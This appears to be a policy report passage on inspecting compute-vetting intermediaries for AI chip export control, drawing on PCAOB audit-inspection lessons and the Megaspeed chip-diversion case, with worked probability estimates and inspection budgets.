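The PCAOB could test Kramer's theory with its own files. If inspectors sent firms as many comment forms in 2025 as in 2024 but fewer became published findings, someone above the inspectors was more lenient. If they sent far fewer, the cause of the drop in findings lies in the audits themselves, the choice of audits to inspect or the inspectors' own judgment.

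There is a partial precedent in the estimates that PCAOB staff published in March 2025 for the 2024 inspections, which counted audits whose comment forms were likely to become findings. The later figures from Jha are slightly lower, at 38% instead of 39% for all firms, 53% instead of 56% for the smaller US firms, and 24% instead of 26% for foreign members of the networks. Few of the expected findings therefore disappeared in that round, although the chair left in the middle of it. If the inspectors' records from December 2025 showed a similar estimate of perhaps 9% for the four largest firms, that would count strongly against Kramer's theory, while an estimate of 15% would leave the board with a lot to explain.

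To check the inspectors' judgment, someone else has to read the audits that passed. Suppose 20% of the 2025 audits were still deficient by the standards of 2024. That would be 51 of the 256. Inspectors reported 20, so the other 31 would be among the 236 that passed. A second reader who took 30 of those 236 at random would draw about four deficient audits on average, and would have about a 99% chance of drawing at least one. Experienced auditors disagree about borderline cases, so the reader should also take 30 audits that passed in 2024 for comparison, without knowing which year each audit came from.

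The share of audits found deficient also depends on how much of each audit inspectors read. If they read ten parts of each audit, and each part independently has a 2.2% chance of a serious fault, they will find 20% of audits deficient. If they read only four parts, the rate falls to 8.5%, even though the auditors, the standards and the number of audits are the same. The PCAOB's reports list the areas that inspectors examined most often, so an outsider could start to check how much they read. At EY, for example, they looked at revenue in 42 of the 64 audits and found one deficiency.

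Restatements, which are later corrections to companies' accounts, will take much longer to help. The Center for Audit Quality counted only one for 2025, so it could take several years to tell better audits from luck.

### Safeguards for a compute scheme

A compute regulator can have such records from the beginning. After each quarter, the inspection body should publish how many files it chose at random, how many it chose for risk, and how much of each file it read, along with the separate deficiency rates suggested earlier. By then it will have changed its criteria, so nobody could use the figures to prepare. If the PCAOB had published a rate for randomly chosen audits in both years, everyone could see whether easier selections explain part of the fall.

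Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, Bloomberg Law reports. That may be sensible for adding files to an inspection, but an intermediary's own view of its customers should not be used to rule any out.

The inspection body should also keep its inspectors' first written findings, with a reason for each one it drops, and send the legislature both the draft and the final report. In the United States this material is confidential. Kramer thinks an exception for public proceedings would let Congress obtain it, but no court has ruled on this. He also notes that firms are free to tell a client's audit committee what changed. Compute findings would be easier to share because they refer to entry numbers instead of customers. But comparing the draft with the final report would only reveal findings that were written down and then removed. Inspectors who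 expect a finding to be dropped may not write it down at all.

A second reader covers that weakness if they do not answer to the same people as the inspectors. The SEC would be a poor second reader for the PCAOB because it picks the board and approves its budget. For compute, the legislature's auditor could do the work, much as the GAO tests federal agencies by sending them fictitious applicants. Suppose the careful intermediary gets worse until 9 of its 60 sampled files are deficient, but friendly inspectors report only 3. A second reader who checks 10 of the 57 files that passed has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the other six. This exposes no new customers, because inspectors have already opened those files. The second reading has to happen every year. India's national auditor compared Gujarat's pollution audits with other measurements, but it did not publish the results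 for the 2017 to 2019 reports until 2022.

The regulator can also test inspectors with files whose faults it already knows. When the lax intermediary clears 10 of the 20 test customers, it creates 10 files, each with a fault the regulator wrote down in advance. The officials who run the tests could add five of these files to the part of the sample chosen for risk. An inspector who passes the file for application 3,107, where nobody asked the technical director about the model, has missed something a careful reader should notice. Inspectors must not learn which files are tests, so the number should vary from year to year.

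When a newspaper or an informer exposes a false clearance, someone should check whether inspectors had read that file and whether the fault was visible in it. The check can clear the inspectors as well as implicate them. At BF Borgers, the audit firm whose staff copied old working papers, PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in almost every audit they read, so the delay was in acting on the findings. A compute regulator should therefore publish how long it takes to impose a penalty after each serious finding. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) describes the five specialised enforcement units that the PCAOB created in November, one of them for the global networks. The number of cases these units bring will be better evidence of enforcement than the reorganisation itself.

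The inspector's funding is simpler to protect. At the $60 an hour used earlier, reading 60 files and re-checking 286 customers at each of three intermediaries would cost about $270,000 a year, or $22 for each of their 12,000 applicants. A law could set that fee for five years at a time, so that a government annoyed by a finding could not cut it the next year. The PCAOB is also funded by a fee, paid by listed companies and brokers, but the SEC approves the amount every year. Atkins defends this as a check on a body with considerable power over audit firms. He has a point, because an inspection body with guaranteed income may grow wasteful. An outside audit of its spending would address that without putting its budget at risk. Fixed funding would not have protected the PCAOB's members, however. Their terms end in different years, yet the SEC replaced three sitting members at once. The leaders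 of inspection bodies need a law that allows their removal only for stated misconduct or neglect.

Rules on changing jobs have to cover moves in both directions, and the waiting periods suggested earlier do little about people who arrive from the industry. Logothetis retired from EY in 2019, more than six years before his appointment, so a two- or three-year ban would not have affected him. A lifelong ban would exclude many of the people who understand the work. A better rule would keep officials out of every decision about a former employer, including decisions on draft findings, and require each report to list who took part and who stood aside.

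## A year of checks on one intermediary, worked through

Most of these checks use the same register, the same files and some of the same staff, so a regulator should plan them together. A calendar for one intermediary might look like this:

| When | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Before the year starts | Deposits a hash of its list of 20 test customers with a court, and names the lottery draws that will pick the files |
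| With every decision | Receives the hash of the sealed file |
| One or two a month, at irregular intervals | Sends the test customers |
| Every month | Has outsiders re-check about 24 customers, half of them high-risk |
| Every quarter | Matches the providers' billed accounts with the register, and has inspectors read 15 files |
| All year | Takes tips |
| After the year ends | Removes the test customers from the register, compares refusals with other intermediaries, and reveals the tests |

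The monthly re-checks also give the regulator a ready-made batch in which to hide the entries named in a tip.

The official who holds the list of test customers should take them out of the re-check batches, because a re-checker would waste five hours on each one and might recognise it as a test. But the official must leave them in the lottery for file inspections. The intermediary can repeat the lottery calculation, so if the inspectors skipped a selected entry, it would be obvious that the entry was a test.

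The regulator can act as soon as the intermediary clears a sixth test customer. For the lax intermediary, that happens at about the twelfth test on average, or early August if the tests are evenly spaced. Checking the count after each test causes no extra false alarms, because an intermediary with six clearances in August will still have at least six in December.

### Which check exposes which intermediary

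Suppose the regulator puts half of its 286 re-checks into the 200 high-risk clearances. A typical year would produce these results:

| Check | Careful | Lax | Corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching billed accounts with the register | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds sold clearances only if they are off the register |
| Refusals, of 4,000 | 72 | 40 | 68 |
| Chance of clearing 6 or more of 20 test customers | 1% | 98% | 1% |
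| Files with too little evidence, of 60 | 3 | 48 | 3 |
| Chance that the re-checks include a sold clearance | None to find | None to find | Over 99% if all four are high-risk, 75% if one is, 14% if none is |
| Chance that a colleague reports a sold clearance | None to report | None to report | 27% |
| Chance that a false clearance exposed by an incident was sold | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The lax intermediary stands out on refusals, test customers and files. The corrupt one looks almost the same as the careful one on all three, so the regulator has to rely on risk-weighted re-checks, a tip or an incident to catch it.

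Tips and re-checks work best together. If the same three colleagues know about all four sales, the chance that at least one method finds a sale is 37% when none of the four sales is in the high-risk group, and 82% when one is. These figures assume that re-checkers recognise a sold clearance when they see one.

Weighting the sample toward the high-risk group also catches more honest mistakes. If four of the careful intermediary's eight false clearances are in that group, the re-checkers will find about three false clearances a year across the whole weighted sample, compared with 0.6 in an evenly spread one. A regulator that used the same alarm threshold for both samples would accuse the careful intermediary much too often.

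### Two budgets

The hours below are illustrative. They use the earlier figures of five hours for a re-check and one for reading a file. The 40 hours for each test customer is a guess that covers forming the company, opening its bank account, writing its technical plan and answering the vetter's calls.

| Hours a year for one intermediary | Full programme | Half-size programme |
|---|---|---|
| Matching accounts and comparing refusals | 100 | 100 |
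| Test customers | 800 (20 customers) | 400 (10 customers) |
| Reading 60 files, interviews and a second reader | 100 | 100 |
| Re-checks | 1,430 (286 customers) | 600 (120 customers) |
| Checking tips | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 2,530 | 1,300 |
| Chance that test customers expose the lax intermediary | 98% | 83% |
| Chance of re-checking a sold clearance, if one of the four is high-risk | 75% | 54% |

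The full programme needs about 1.7 people. At $60 an hour, it costs about $38 per applicant, compared with $300 for the vetting. The half-size programme costs just under $20 per applicant. Neither programme's cost includes managers, lawyers or the work that follows a finding.

The regulator should cut re-checks outside the high-risk group first. Reducing them from 143 to 14 saves 645 hours. Keeping those 14 means that anyone selling low-risk clearances still risks being caught, but they are too few to estimate how many barred customers are using the data centres.

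High-risk re-checks can then fall from 143 to 106 and still have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four sold clearances, if all four are in that group. After that, the number of test customers can be cut to ten, with an alarm at four.

Reading files should be the last check to cut, since it costs little and almost always exposes the lax intermediary. Test customers are still worth the money because a lax intermediary can learn to collect every document without assessing them. An inspector might pass its files, but it would still approve a test customer it should have rejected.

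### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose the regulator has reason to think that one intermediary in ten is lax and the rest are careful. It sends 20 test customers to one intermediary, which clears six or more of them.

Imagine 1,000 such intermediaries, of which 100 are lax and 900 careful. About 98 of the lax ones would set off the alarm. So would about 10 of the careful ones, through bad luck. Of the 108 alarms, 98 come from lax intermediaries, or 91%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

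P(lax, given an alarm) = (0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.011) ≈ 0.91

One flagged intermediary in eleven is therefore careful, which is too many for a regulator to ban firms on this evidence alone.

The 91% figure applies when the regulator knows only that the alarm went off. A regulator that also knows how many test customers the intermediary cleared can better estimate the chance that the intermediary is lax. That chance is only 32% if it cleared exactly six, 81% if it cleared seven, and over 99.9% if it cleared ten. The 91% average is high because most lax intermediaries clear more than seven.

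The answer also depends on the assumed share of lax intermediaries. If it were 1% rather than 10%, an alarm would raise the chance that this intermediary is lax to just 47%. A regulator in its first year has no record to base the 10% on, so it should try several starting values and see whether its decision changes.

### Repeating the check

The easiest way to check the alarm is to read ten of the intermediary's files, chosen at random. If at least five have too little evidence, the chance that the intermediary is lax rises from 91% to well over 99.9%. If fewer than five do, the chance falls to about 6%, and the regulator should look for a fault in its own tests. For example, three of the test customers may have come from the same batch and had flaws that were impossible to find.

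The third vetter already gives a second opinion after a bad re-check. After a bad file inspection, another inspector can read the file without knowing the first inspector's view.

### Finding out how far the problem goes

Once the regulator is sure of a fault, it can use the register to learn whether the fault is limited to one vetter or one month, or affects the whole firm.

Suppose the re-checkers find a false clearance that V03 signed in July, and the explanation looks suspicious. The firm has 13 vetters, so she will have decided on about 300 applications in the year, including about 15 high-risk clearances. Re-checking those 15 takes 75 hours. Re-checking all 300 would take 1,500, so the regulator should start with the large orders and the decisions she made around the date of the false clearance. If several vetters have thin files from July, the firm may have been short of staff that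 month, and the regulator can sample July more heavily.

Coincidences are common in such small numbers. If the careful intermediary's re-checks turn up three honest mistakes, there is about a 22% chance that the same vetter made at least two of them. The regulator should therefore judge V03 on the new sample and leave out the cases that drew its attention to her.

Customers who already have their clearances need vetting again too. That means at most 300 customers if the fault is V03's alone, or nearly 4,000 if it is the whole firm's.

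### Restricting the intermediary

The regulator has to limit further damage while it investigates. It can send new high-risk applicants to the other two intermediaries rather than impose a sudden ban, which would strand lawful customers, as the ban on BF Borgers did. At 200 applicants a year, this adds about four a week, or 20 hours of work shared among 26 vetters. The restricted intermediary still handles university groups and small orders, and its existing customers keep temporary clearances. If only V03 is under suspicion, the firm can take her off vetting and carry on.

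American export control already separates restriction from punishment. The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, without proving an offence. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (Federal Register, 2025). In 2024 the department listed one company for diverting goods to Russia and for evasive behaviour that prevented official checks or made them inaccurate (Federal Register, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024).

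A compute regulator could likewise restrict an intermediary on reasonable cause, including for obstructing inspectors, and reserve fines and bans for what it can prove. Since it will sometimes restrict an honest firm, the restriction should lapse after, say, 90 days unless the regulator produces new evidence. An intermediary that claims to have improved can take another 20 tests. If its miss rate has fallen to 10%, it has a 99% chance of clearing fewer than six, while one that is still lax has a 2% chance.

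### Handing the case to prosecutors

The regulator can deal with carelessness through its own penalties. If the evidence suggests that someone knew a clearance was false, the regulator should refer the case to prosecutors before questioning the vetter, who might otherwise destroy messages or warn the buyer. It can give prosecutors the attestation, the deposited hash, the re-checkers' evidence and, with the court's permission, the sealed copies.

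Suspending the customer also warns the intermediary. But if the regulator waits, a barred company may go on using 1,000 chips for months while prosecutors build a case. It is probably better for investigators to arrive at the intermediary with a warrant on the same morning the provider cuts off the customer.

### Working back from an incident

Sometimes the regulator learns of a false clearance from outside. Suppose a newspaper reports that customer 1,108, the software company in Singapore that Mr Tan claims to own, belongs to a group in Shenzhen. After the provider suspends the company, an inspector opens the file and works through four questions:

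1. Was the customer barred on the day of the clearance? If the Shenzhen group bought it six months later, the clearance was true, and the fault is that nobody checked again.
2. Does the file match its hash?
3. Which record would have revealed the owner on that day, and could a vetter have obtained it?
4. Did the vetter look for that record, in this file and in similar ones?

| What the inspector finds | Likely explanation | What the regulator does next |
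|---|---|---|
| The vetter did every required check, and only an unusual source names the owner | The customer deceived her | Looks for the same nominee in other files and copies the trick for next year's test customers |
| The vetter skipped the check here and in many other files | She was careless | Charges the firm for missing work and re-checks her riskier clearances |
| The vetter skipped the check here but hardly anywhere else, or left out a record she had | Someone may have paid her | Refers the case and has investigators look for the money |

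The regulator should read the last row with caution, because even the careful intermediary has too little evidence in one file out of 20, and a single missing extract may be an ordinary lapse. The regulator should also not estimate a miss rate from incidents, because reporters investigate large and interesting customers and hardly ever small ones.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November, shows how hard it is to work backwards without a sealed file. No independent intermediary appears to have vetted the company, though Nvidia, which sold it chips, did check it. No authority has established that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

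US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company for an end-use check, which is meant to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and has disclosed no charges. The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia's own decision. Senator Pete Ricketts has asked why it took so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

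Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that his company had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because computers containing its chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia came to think that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). In an earlier interview, he had said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips there (Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*). Both statements could be true if the count covered only installed chips, which is a good reason for an inspection report to list what the inspectors could not see.

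In December 2025 Megaspeed defended itself by naming the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia among the institutions that had inspected or reviewed it without finding evidence of illegal transfers. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made such checks, which sites they covered and what they found, but had received no reply when it published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. By then it was public that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data reported by Thairath Online. Bloomberg had also found gaps between the company's imports and its declared data-centre capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. An inspector who counts chips at one site needs those totals to know how many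 should be elsewhere.

Company records also showed that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment to a Singapore firm as security for its obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The Singapore firm's ultimate parent is Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The pledge does not make Alibaba the owner, and American rules then allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips outside China. But a careful vetter who found the pledge would have asked who was paying for the equipment and who would use it, and would have kept the answers.

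It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the checks. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. An attestation with a named signatory would have settled this. Huang also acknowledged he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. An intermediary should require such disclosures from anyone with influence over its vetting.

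Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, but has not disclosed how many chips it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The count may be accurate, but Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. A regulator should therefore appoint its own people to repeat part of the count.

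Serial numbers could make tracing much easier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts how Bloomberg found one for a rack of advanced Nvidia chips in filings for a loan to a company at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. A public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, which declined to name the first buyer. How the rack reached Shanghai is still unclear. If sellers had to give the regulator each rack's serial number and destination, officials could trace a rack like this one to the data centre that first received it, and ask for the clearances of the customers who were supposed to be using it.
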